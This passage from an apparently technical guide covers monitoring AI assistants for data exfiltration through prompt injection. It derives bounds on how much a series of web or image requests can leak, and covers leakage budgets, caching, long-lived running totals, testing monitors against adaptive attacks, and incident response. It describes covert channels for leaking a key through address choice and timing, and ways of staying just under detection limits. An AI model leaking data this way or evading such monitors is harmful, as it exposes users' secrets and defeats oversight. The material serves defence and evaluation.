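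The search also shows that a narrow rule can keep false alarms rare. About half of the matching pages were harmless, including tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, but that is still fewer than one false match per 100,000 pages, as low as the false-alarm rate in Axelsson's example. However, the study can't measure how many injections the search missed, and it would probably have missed the EchoLeak email.

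Moderate growth in attacks makes little difference to an alert rule's precision. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. If attacks on the invented assistant rose by the same proportion, the precision of the "all" rule with overlap would rise from about 6% to about 8%. Halving the overlap between the generation and rendering checks would raise it to about 12%.

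## Leaks spread over many requests

The alert rules so far score one answer at a time. An attacker can get past them by spreading a secret over many requests that each reveal very little. Suppose the employee's mailbox also contains a 16-character access key, and an injection makes the assistant choose public web pages according to that key. No request contains any of the key's text, so exact matching, decoding, fingerprints and canaries all find nothing. A user might also have wanted to read any of these pages.

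At least one real product has leaked data this way. In the case Willison reported, the data leaked through the links that Claude's web tool followed. Lan and colleagues tested a cruder version, in which an agent sent a key in pieces, and they recommend correlating requests and limiting their rate in each session. To do this well, a monitor needs an estimate of how much each request could have revealed.

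### The most that one request can reveal

If a host has *N* acceptable addresses, a request to that host is a choice among *N* options. It reveals at most log₂ *N* bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A series of *k* requests can take *Nᵏ* different forms, so it reveals at most

*k* × log₂ *N* bits.

With 36 addresses, each request reveals at most 5.17 bits. A random 16-character key drawn from 36 symbols has 36¹⁶ possible values, or 82.7 bits. An attacker therefore needs at least 16 requests to learn the whole key.

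This limit holds however the attacker encodes the key. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the theft of a model's weights through its output. If a verifier accepts only n tokens at a given step, the choice among them conveys at most log₂ n bits, and the paper adds up these limits over all the steps. According to the paper, real leaks are likely to be much smaller than this worst case.

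The bound is useful only if something restricts which addresses the model can write. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, counts up to 6 bits for each character of base64 text. Without that restriction, 14 such characters in a single request can carry the key.

An index of public addresses, like OpenAI's, imposes this restriction. The monitor should count the indexed addresses at the destination host, not on the whole web, because the attacker can read only the logs of hosts they control. A stricter check reduces *N*. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that in December 2023 only nine of 36 single-character image addresses passed OpenAI's check. With nine addresses, leaking the key would take at least 27 requests.

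Requests can also leak data through their timing, which *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists as a separate channel. If a host can distinguish four lengths of delay as well as the address, each request can reveal 7.17 bits, and 12 requests could be enough. Metere's monitor counters this by releasing messages at a fixed pace. In tests against his own encoders, rounding the send times left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while a fixed pace closed it.

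### Caching and once-per-session limits

OpenAI acknowledges that, under its public-address scheme, an agent can still leak data through its choice of which indexed addresses to visit. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger suggests two further controls for this channel. The software could cache each response for a few minutes, so that a repeated request doesn't reach the host, or it could stop the agent from visiting the same full address twice in a session. He adds that requests sometimes arrive out of order, which also hinders the attacker.

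With 16 fetches, each to a different one of 36 addresses, the attacker learns at most log₂(36!/20!) bits if the order of the fetches is preserved, and at most log₂(36!/(20! × 16!)) bits if it isn't.

| Rule | Most that 16 requests can reveal | Possible keys left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats allowed, order preserved | 82.7 bits | 1 |
| Each address once, order preserved | 77.0 bits | 52 |
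| Repeats allowed, order lost | 42.7 bits | About 1 trillion |
| Each address once, order lost | 32.8 bits | About 1 quadrillion |

Most of the reduction in leakage comes from losing the order of the requests. Allowing each address only once removes less than 6 bits if the host can still see the order, and an attacker could make up for that with two more requests. Without the order, 36 addresses can reveal at most 36 bits under the once-only rule, because the host learns only whether the agent requested each one.

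An operator should sort requests deliberately rather than rely on their order being lost by chance. Metere's monitor sorts unsigned images by a hash of their content before sending them, so the attacker can't choose the sequence. An assistant could similarly wait until an answer is complete and then request its images in alphabetical order, although the images would appear later. This doesn't work for web browsing, where an agent often has to read one page before it can choose the next, so the 77-bit figure is the realistic one there.

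Both of Rehberger's proposals also weaken as the number of addresses grows, and he points out that a site could have thousands in the index. With 4,096 addresses, each request can reveal 12 bits. Leaking the key then takes at least seven requests if their order is preserved and nine if it isn't, even when the agent can use each address only once.

Caching is easier on users than refusing a second visit, since they can still return to a page. But Rehberger's suggestion of a few minutes is probably too short. With a five-minute cache, the same 36 addresses become usable again each time it expires, so three periods can leak up to 108 bits even if the order within each period is lost. The cache should last at least as long as the session, so news pages and share prices will sometimes be out of date.

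### Setting a leakage budget

A leakage budget is a limit on the total that a series of requests may reveal. For a random secret of *H* bits, an operator can decide how many bits, *g*, must stay unknown to the attacker, and set the budget to

*B* = *H* − *g*.

Keeping 50 bits of the key unknown leaves a budget of 32.7 bits, which allows six requests to a host with 36 addresses. Some products let developers cap the number of requests. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* recommends such a cap where exfiltration is a concern, and warns that some risk remains. A cap of five fetches would allow up to 25.8 bits with 36 addresses and up to 60 bits with 4,096.

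A budget that protects the key does little to protect the contract price. A five-digit price has at most 100,000 possible values, or 16.6 bits, so four requests could reveal it. If the attacker already knows that the price is between 45,000 and 50,000 euros, three could be enough.

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) found the same tension in a system that gets help from a cloud model while limiting what the cloud learns about private documents. The system uses a ledger to count each answer against a budget. A cap of 16 nats (about 23 bits) per answer kept much of the benefit of the cloud model's help on one question-answering test, but was too loose to protect a short secret. The paper recommends setting the budget according to how much the user is willing to let others infer.

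No useful budget can protect a single sensitive yes-or-no answer, such as whether a merger is going ahead or whether an employee is ill. Leaking the answer takes only one bit, and Metere notes that an agent can always leak one bit by sending a message or staying silent. For such facts, an operator needs the rerun test for dependence on private data, or a way to make requests that don't depend on the data.

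Liang and colleagues built a defense of the second kind. When the agent opens an outside page, the software fetches everything the page links to, regardless of what the user asked, and the agent then chooses among the stored copies. If the agent needs something else, the software fetches it along with randomly chosen pages, in random order. They tested the defense against an attack that infers what a user is asking about from the links an agent follows. The defense lowered the attack's F1 score from 0.89 to 0.39, while four existing defenses, including FIDES, lowered it by at most 0.03.

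The attack's recall fell only slightly, from 0.92 to 0.91, but its precision fell from 0.87 to 0.29. The attacker still recovered nearly all the true topics, along with many false ones. An attacker who can observe the same user repeatedly might be able to filter out the false topics, since the user's interests mostly stay the same while the random pages change.

The defense also increased page fetches by a factor of 4.3 to 4.5. The counts without the defense, 6.5 and 5.9 fetches per query, match the average number of times the attacker's site tested the agent, so they probably leave out the rest of the task. The agents' tasks involved 55 pages on average, so the same increase across all of them would mean about 240 fetches per task.

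### Keeping the running totals

Checking a budget requires a running total over a chosen group of requests. Each grouping misses some leaks, so it makes sense to keep all three of these totals.

| Total kept for each | Leak it can catch | Leak it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Many requests in one conversation | One that continues in a new conversation |
| User | Requests spread over a user's sessions | One that takes a little from each of many users |
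| Destination | Requests from many users to one host | One that uses several hosts |

Metere keeps a total for each destination as a leaky bucket, which rises with each suspicious message and drains at a fixed rate. He also limits how many destinations the monitor tracks, because an attacker could otherwise exhaust its memory by inventing new ones. Grouping hosts by registered domain helps, since the owner of a domain can create any number of host names under it. But on a shared service such as Google Docs, one domain covers millions of unrelated people, so harmless traffic will fill up the domain's total.

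Chauhan and Revankar tested a session total on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight turns that leaked a little. With a limit of 10 bits, it caught 90% of them, at turn 9 on average. A classifier that judged each turn separately caught 12%. The conversations that the session total missed had their leaks early and ended before the total reached the limit.

The paper's monitor uses a trained model to estimate the leak in each turn, and the estimate can be too low. It also cannot exceed 4.09 bits per turn, so the total needs at least three turns to reach the 10-bit budget. This makes the reported rate of zero false blocks hard to interpret. The paper describes measuring false positives on 1,000 harmless prompts, and if the monitor scored each prompt separately, none could have reached the budget.

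The log₂ *N* bound has the opposite fault of counting harmless requests as leaks, though it never understates what the choice of address could reveal. At 5.17 bits each, the 55 pages of an ordinary task would count as 284 bits, more than three times the size of the key. A newsletter with 40 images would count as 207 bits.

An operator can avoid much of this overestimate by counting choices instead of requests. If the software always shows either all of the newsletter's images or none, the addresses reveal at most one bit to the host, however many images load. If the model picks which images to show, the choice can reveal up to 40 bits, not counting any information in their order. CamoLeak exploited a choice of this kind. Requests also need not be counted when the context holds no private data, or when no outside content could have steered them.

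Even with these exceptions, long research tasks will often exceed a 32-bit budget. When one does, it seems better to run the slower rerun test than to block. That test should cover the whole series of requests, because a different key may leave any single request unchanged.

### How long to keep the totals

If the running total resets every night, an attacker can leak up to the limit again each day. Refilling the allowance gradually has a similar effect. A bucket that holds *C* bits and refills by *r* bits a day lets through up to *C* + *rT* bits in *T* days. With a capacity of 32 bits and a refill of 5 bits a day, the whole key could leak in 11 days.

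The window should therefore last as long as the secret matters. If the company replaces the key every 90 days, the total for that key should cover all 90 days without refilling. The window for the contract price should last until the negotiation ends. A date of birth never stops mattering, so no window is long enough, and the operator has to either accept some risk or keep the date out of contexts that contain outside content.

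Sessions are especially poor boundaries when an assistant has memory. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* explains that ChatGPT's chat history feature places information from past conversations in the context of a new one. A web page that the user opens in June could leak something they mentioned in March. Memory can also carry the attacker's instruction into later sessions, so the email can arrive in one session and the requests can start in another. If the monitor keeps provenance labels on memories, it can add the later requests to a total for the original email.

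A request can also come long after the agent has finished. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft Copilot Cowork that let agents email the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those messages could leak data when displayed. The request would go out when the user opened the message, perhaps days later and in a mail program that the assistant's session log doesn't cover. To add the request to the right total, the monitor needs the ID of the answer in which the agent wrote the message.

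The totals need little storage. At 100 bytes each, totals for 10,000 employees with 1,000 destinations each take up about a gigabyte. An operator can keep them much longer than the full logs because they contain no message text. Access should still be restricted, since they show which sites each employee's assistant has visited. When the monitor runs out of room, it should merge its oldest entries into one combined total for the user. If it deleted them, an attacker could erase a total near its limit by causing requests to many new destinations.

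Long-lived totals also help against an attacker who has worked out the limit and stays just under it. Zhang and colleagues recommend watching for request volumes that repeatedly approach a quota without exceeding it. One session that ends at 30 bits of a 32-bit limit is unremarkable, but ten in a row from the same user to the same host are worth rerunning.

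## Testing the monitor and acting on its alerts

So far, the case for joining records rests on how past attacks worked and on calculations with invented rates. No one seems to have published an evaluation of a monitor that joins all three layers, including what loads on a user's screen. An operator who wants to know whether a joined monitor is worth running will have to test one on their own assistant.

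### Comparing the joined monitor with a strong rival

The test needs a single set of traffic that contains both attacks and harmless use, with records from all three layers. The operator runs the best single-layer detector and the joined monitor on this traffic, sets their thresholds so that both raise the same number of false alarms, and then checks which one catches more attacks.

Unless detectors are compared at the same false-alarm rate, one can score higher just by flagging more of everything. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded agent runs in which general monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. The rules also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, which would mean about 293,000 false alarms a day for the hypothetical assistant with a million daily answers.

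Whether a detector comes out ahead can depend on what it is compared with. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* tests a detector that combines text detection with predictions about later stages of an attack and a check on whether the email demands something the user didn't ask for. At a strict threshold, the combined detector had a mean F1 of 0.406, compared with 0.216 for the best of five ready-made detectors. But GPT-4.1 mini, simply asked to judge the same text, had a higher mean F1 than the combined detector.

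A joined monitor also has to outperform a filter on answers to justify its complexity. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations against an automated attacker that learned from its failures. The only one that held was a filter in the application's own code that checked each answer before delivery, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. However, a filter on answers can't stop data that leaves in a tool call.

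The operator should then remove one layer at a time from the joined monitor. Past attacks suggest what each removal might cost:

| Layer removed | Records the monitor loses | Attack that should become harder to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Source and sensitivity of each document | EchoLeak, where an outside email and an internal file shared a context |
| Generation | Raw answer and tool calls | ShadowLeak, where the data left encoded in a tool call |
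| Rendering | Requests that left, with their times | SearchLeak, where the browser loaded an image that the software then removed |

The threshold needs resetting after each removal to keep the false alarms equal. The email paper didn't keep them exactly equal, since its simplest version flagged 3 of 339 harmless look-alikes and its full version flagged 7.

Its results also show why it is better to test parts by removing them from the full monitor than by adding them to a weak one. Adding the stage predictions raised mean F1 from 0.281 to 0.348 when the detector otherwise used only text and rules. When the detector already compared the email with the user's request, adding them raised mean F1 from 0.386 to 0.406, a gain well within the variation between data splits. If removing a layer does not lower recall, the operator can stop collecting that layer's records for detection and hold less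 private data, though investigators may still need some of those records.

### What the test traffic should contain

Most of the harmless traffic used for testing should come from real use, including requests that resemble exfiltration, such as tracking images and map links. The operator can set thresholds using one month's traffic and count false alarms in the next month's.

Each attack in the test data also needs to be paired with a harmless example. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) showed in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that a classifier could pass a standard test without reading any text. They gave it seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, and it scored 0.91 to 0.98, where guessing would score 0.5. This was possible because attacks in the test data arrived at predictable moments and made the text longer.

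To fix this, the researchers paired each attack with the same conversation without the injection, and with a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. In familiar applications, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the injection-free conversations. Adding these pairs to the training data reduced this to 17%. For a leak monitor, each attack could be paired with the same mailbox without the stranger's email. It would also be useful to pair it with a case that keeps an outside email but has the employee authorize the request, as in the supplier example.

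The private data in the attack runs should be fake. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an agent a made-up secret and tools that only recorded what it tried to send. They counted an attack as successful only if the secret leaked when the page was malicious and did not leak when the page was clean. The secret had no legitimate use in the task, so any outgoing call that contained it was a leak. They acknowledge that a secret allowed to go to one host but not another would be a harder and more realistic test. The contract price is that kind of secret, so some harmless tasks should involve sending it to a person entitled to it.

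The sandbox needs a real browser to display the answers, because recording tools can't show what a browser would load. It must also send every request for an outside address to a server the operator controls.

Before scoring any detector, the operator should check that the logs are complete, because a gap in the log could be mistaken for a weak detector. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, do this by running a fixed set of known actions and comparing a control's own records with those of the operating system's kernel. They classify each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. They list 15 paths by which an agent can act, and conclude from the designs that five, including background processes and scheduled jobs, bypass every control placed above the kernel. Their test workload covered only four of the 15. An operator can extend the method to the user's screen by displaying a marked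 image, link and preview, then checking that each appears in the log.

Attacks that have since been patched, such as EchoLeak and CamoLeak, are good test cases, but the sandbox has to restore the vulnerability each one exploited. Otherwise, the patch would stop the attack before the monitor had anything to detect.

The test attacks should also be newer than the training attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public contest in which entrants attacked a simulated email assistant. Entrants knew the assistant's defenses, which the organizers strengthened before a second phase. The email paper trained a detector to recognize the fully successful entries. F1 was only 0.167 when the two phases were mixed at random, and zero when the detector was trained on the first phase and tested on the second.

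Finally, some testers should get the joined monitor's rules and thresholds, its list of permitted hosts, and its verdict on each attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks by adapting attacks to each one, with success rates above 90% for most. These testers' results need a separate score, because averaging them with results from old attacks would hide a weakness that a determined attacker could find.

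### The nearest published test

Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) come closest to the comparison above in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*. Their system, Argus, links the user's request to the files an agent reads and the network connections it then tries to make. They compared Argus with DataSentinel, which checks only documents, and CaMeL, which restricts tool calls. The table gives results for an agent running on GPT-5.1.

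| Defense | Attacks stopped, of 126 | Harmless scenarios flagged, of 43 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 28 | 9 | 100% |
| CaMeL | 69 | 2 | 77.0% |
| Argus | 77 | 0 | 98.2% |

A separate program checked whether each attack had taken effect, so Argus's own alerts didn't count as proof of success, and attacks that Argus detected too late counted as failures. Both choices make the scoring sounder, and many evaluations neglect them.

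The comparison suggests that joining records helps, but it isn't conclusive. Kashyap and colleagues didn't compare the defenses at equal false-alarm rates or remove one kind of record at a time. Fifteen of the 77 attacks that Argus stopped came from a group designed to shut Argus down first, which is an odd basis for comparing it with defenses that don't run Argus. Argus stopped only 3 of the 15 attacks in which search results carried the injection. Its false alarms also varied with the agent's model, from none on GPT-5.1 to 12 of 43 on GLM-5.2. The agent ran commands on its own machine, so the test didn't cover exfiltration through an image loaded on a user's screen.

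Other papers cover parts of the problem. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave detectors different views of the same web pages and found that detectors with different views caught different attacks. This is some reason to expect separate records to complement each other, although all of those views came from the ingestion side. In *ChainWatch*, Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) designed a detector for attacks that develop over a whole session, but they haven't built it. They write that no existing benchmark has the labeled sessions needed to test it.

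### How many runs are enough

If a monitor's false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent harmless runs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no false alarms.

| Harmless runs with no false alarm | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 43, as for Argus on GPT-5.1 | 6.7% |
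| 120, as in the Silent Egress control runs | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

A false-alarm rate of 2.5% would mean 25,000 false alarms a day on the invented assistant. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the operator needs about 300,000 harmless runs with no false alarms. If there is one false alarm, the operator needs about 474,000 runs.

These numbers are attainable with real traffic. A company with 40,000 answers a day would reach 300,000 in about eight days, and analysts would need to read only the answers that raised an alert. But the runs have to be independent. If 5,000 employees receive the same newsletter, their summaries amount to little more than one test case, so the operator should also count distinct senders and page layouts.

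Attacks are harder to collect, and a hundred differently worded attacks give a better estimate of a monitor's recall than ten attacks repeated ten times. Rahman and Kim found that one attack idea succeeded anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time depending on its wording. Even the same setup gave 51 successes in 160 trials on one occasion and 64 on another. The usual confidence intervals don't cover either kind of variation.

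Because both monitors face the same attacks, only attacks that one catches and the other misses affect the comparison. Suppose 12% of all attacks are caught only by the joined monitor and 2% only by its rival. The test then needs about 110 distinct attacks for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the 12% falls to 7%, the test needs about 280. The ablation will often have to detect differences this small.

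The test attacks have to work on the assistant, which multiplies the number of attempts needed. In LLMail-Inject, 0.814% of first-phase entries and 0.337% of second-phase entries succeeded completely. At those rates, 110 successes would take about 13,500 entries in the first phase and 32,600 in the second. Most operators won't have that many attempts, so they should find working attacks on an unprotected copy of the assistant and then replay them with the monitor on.

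### A tenth of a second to decide

In the invented log of a harmless summary, the newsletter's image address appeared 2.4 seconds after the employee's request, and the browser requested the image at 2.5 seconds. A list lookup or an exact-match search can finish in that tenth of a second, but a check by another model can't, whether it reads one item or a whole merged record as in AgentSight. According to Kale and Vishwanath, such checks take around a second per item.

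With a one-second check, the operator's three options would work out like this:

| Option | Text first appears | Image loads | Can it stop the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 4.8 seconds | After 4.8 seconds | Yes |
| Show a placeholder for the image | 1.1 seconds | 3.4 seconds | Yes, for images |
| Alert afterwards | 1.1 seconds | 2.5 seconds | No, the verdict comes at 3.4 seconds |

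The placeholder is best for most images because the employee can start reading at the usual time and the image arrives less than a second late. The display software has to draw the placeholder itself and withhold the image's real address from the browser until the check is finished. If the operator uses an image proxy, the proxy can instead wait for the check to finish before it contacts the outside host.

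Rerunning the model without the outside content takes longer. The original answer took about two seconds to reach the image address, so eight reruns would delay the image by about two seconds if run in parallel, or about 17 seconds if run in sequence. Only suspicious answers need to be delayed. The earlier rule that selected about 6,000 answers a day would leave more than 99% of answers unaffected.

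An agent often needs the result of a tool call before it can continue, so a placeholder won't help. Argus instead holds the network connection and, if no verdict arrives in time, ends the command that tried to connect. The agent receives notice that the command failed and can try another way to finish the task. Task completion on GPT-5.1 barely changed, from 98.4% to 98.2%. Kashyap and colleagues report that Argus takes 21 milliseconds to attach to an agent, but they don't report how long it held connections, which matters more to a user.

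An ordinary link loads nothing until the user clicks it, so the monitor has more time to run the slower test and warn the user if the link fails. A messaging app that loads link previews doesn't wait for a click, so the software has to hold the message until the test finishes.

Alerting after a request has gone through makes sense when wrongly blocking it would do more harm than a leak, or when the operator can't hold it. The faster the operator then responds to the alert, the less an attacker can do with the data.

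### After an alert

Microsoft (2026) published a playbook for prompt abuse in March with five steps: find out which AI tools staff use, monitor prompts, restrict access, investigate and respond, and keep checking. In the fourth step, Microsoft's Sentinel product correlates AI activity, outside addresses and file access. In the playbook's example, hidden text in a link skews the summary of a news article but no data leaves, so the example offers little guidance on containing a leak.

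In June, Microsoft (2026) introduced a second playbook that is closer to what an investigator needs. Investigators first establish who used the assistant and when, then what the assistant accessed, and only then weigh alerts against that background. TechInformed reports that the playbook treats a flag for a possible jailbreak as a lead to check, not as a confirmed attack.

Suppose the monitor finds the contract price in a request that has already left. The response could run as follows:

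1. The monitor copies the chain, with everything needed to rerun the model, to separate storage and suspends its automatic deletion. Nobody should open the logged address to see where it leads, because that would send the price again and could alert the attacker.
2. An analyst blocks the destination and, if the route is unclear, turns off images for the whole assistant. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends having at least one such action that staff can take within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause.
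3. The mail team isolates the stranger's email so that no assistant can retrieve it. The team also looks for copies in replies, in the assistant's memory and in files the assistant wrote after reading it. Deleting the email outright would destroy the text needed for a rerun.
4. The analyst searches the ingestion log for every session that read the email, and then for similar messages. Forty mailboxes might have received it, twelve summaries might have included it, and two of those might have caused an unexpected request. Those two sessions come first.
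5. For each of them, the analyst lists the private documents in the context. If the request contains text that nobody can decode, the safe assumption is that any of those documents could have leaked.
6. The owners of any exposed passwords or keys replace them, cancel the old ones, and check whether anyone has used them since the leak. Microsoft's June playbook calls for this even if no suspicious use has turned up, according to TechInformed.

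Steps 3 to 6 can run at the same time, and replacing a stolen key is too urgent to wait for the search of other sessions. A leaked contract price can't be replaced, so the person leading the negotiation needs to know it leaked before the next meeting.

Microsoft's guidance then allows 24 hours for extending the first blocks to variants of the attack, and days or weeks for fixing the cause. It treats blocklists as a stopgap and recommends a watch period after each stage, because one successful test can't show that a fix works on a system whose answers vary. By the same arithmetic as for false alarms, if an injection worked one time in five before the repair, the operator needs 14 failed replays in a row, since a shorter streak would have more than a 5% chance of occurring without any repair. The operator should then add the attack to the test set, so that a later software change doesn't bring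 the flaw back unnoticed.

### Who owns the alert

Different teams often run the three layers. Each team may find nothing wrong in its own records and close the alert, so nobody investigates the leak.

One person should therefore own each alert until someone has checked the joined record. Microsoft advises putting a single incident commander in charge, who gathers what the experts know and doesn't need to be the deepest technical expert in the room. The security team is the natural home for this role, since it already handles alerts outside working hours. A workable division might be:

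| Person or team | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Alert owner in the security team | Decides whether it is a leak, orders containment, closes the alert |
| Mail and document team | Isolates the email and finds its copies |
| Assistant team | Supplies the answer and tool calls, and reruns the model |
| Web team | Blocks hosts, turns off images and supplies the request log |
| Owner of the exposed data | Judges the damage and replaces credentials |

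The alert owner needs access to the restricted store of text and the authority to order a temporary block without a meeting. Arranging that access during an incident wastes time. Microsoft notes that minimal logging and short retention protect users' privacy but leave less evidence, and advises settling this conflict before an incident.

With a hosted assistant, the provider does the assistant team's work and often part of the web team's. The employer should agree with the provider in advance on whom to call, which records the provider will hand over, and how quickly. Without records of the tool calls, an employer could isolate the email and replace its keys but might never learn what other data had left.

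Someone also has to own the monitor, because any team can weaken it by accident. Adding a parser to the display or a host to the allowlist can change both recall and the false-alarm rate, so the owner should rerun the tests after each such change.

Microsoft recommends practicing the response to an AI incident at least once a year. To test a leak monitor, the operator can put an email containing a fake key in a test mailbox, then send the key to its own server in a harmless request. The operator can time how long the teams take to block the server, find every session that read the email, and cancel the key. If the web team waits two hours for someone to approve the block, the operator can work on that delay before a real leak.
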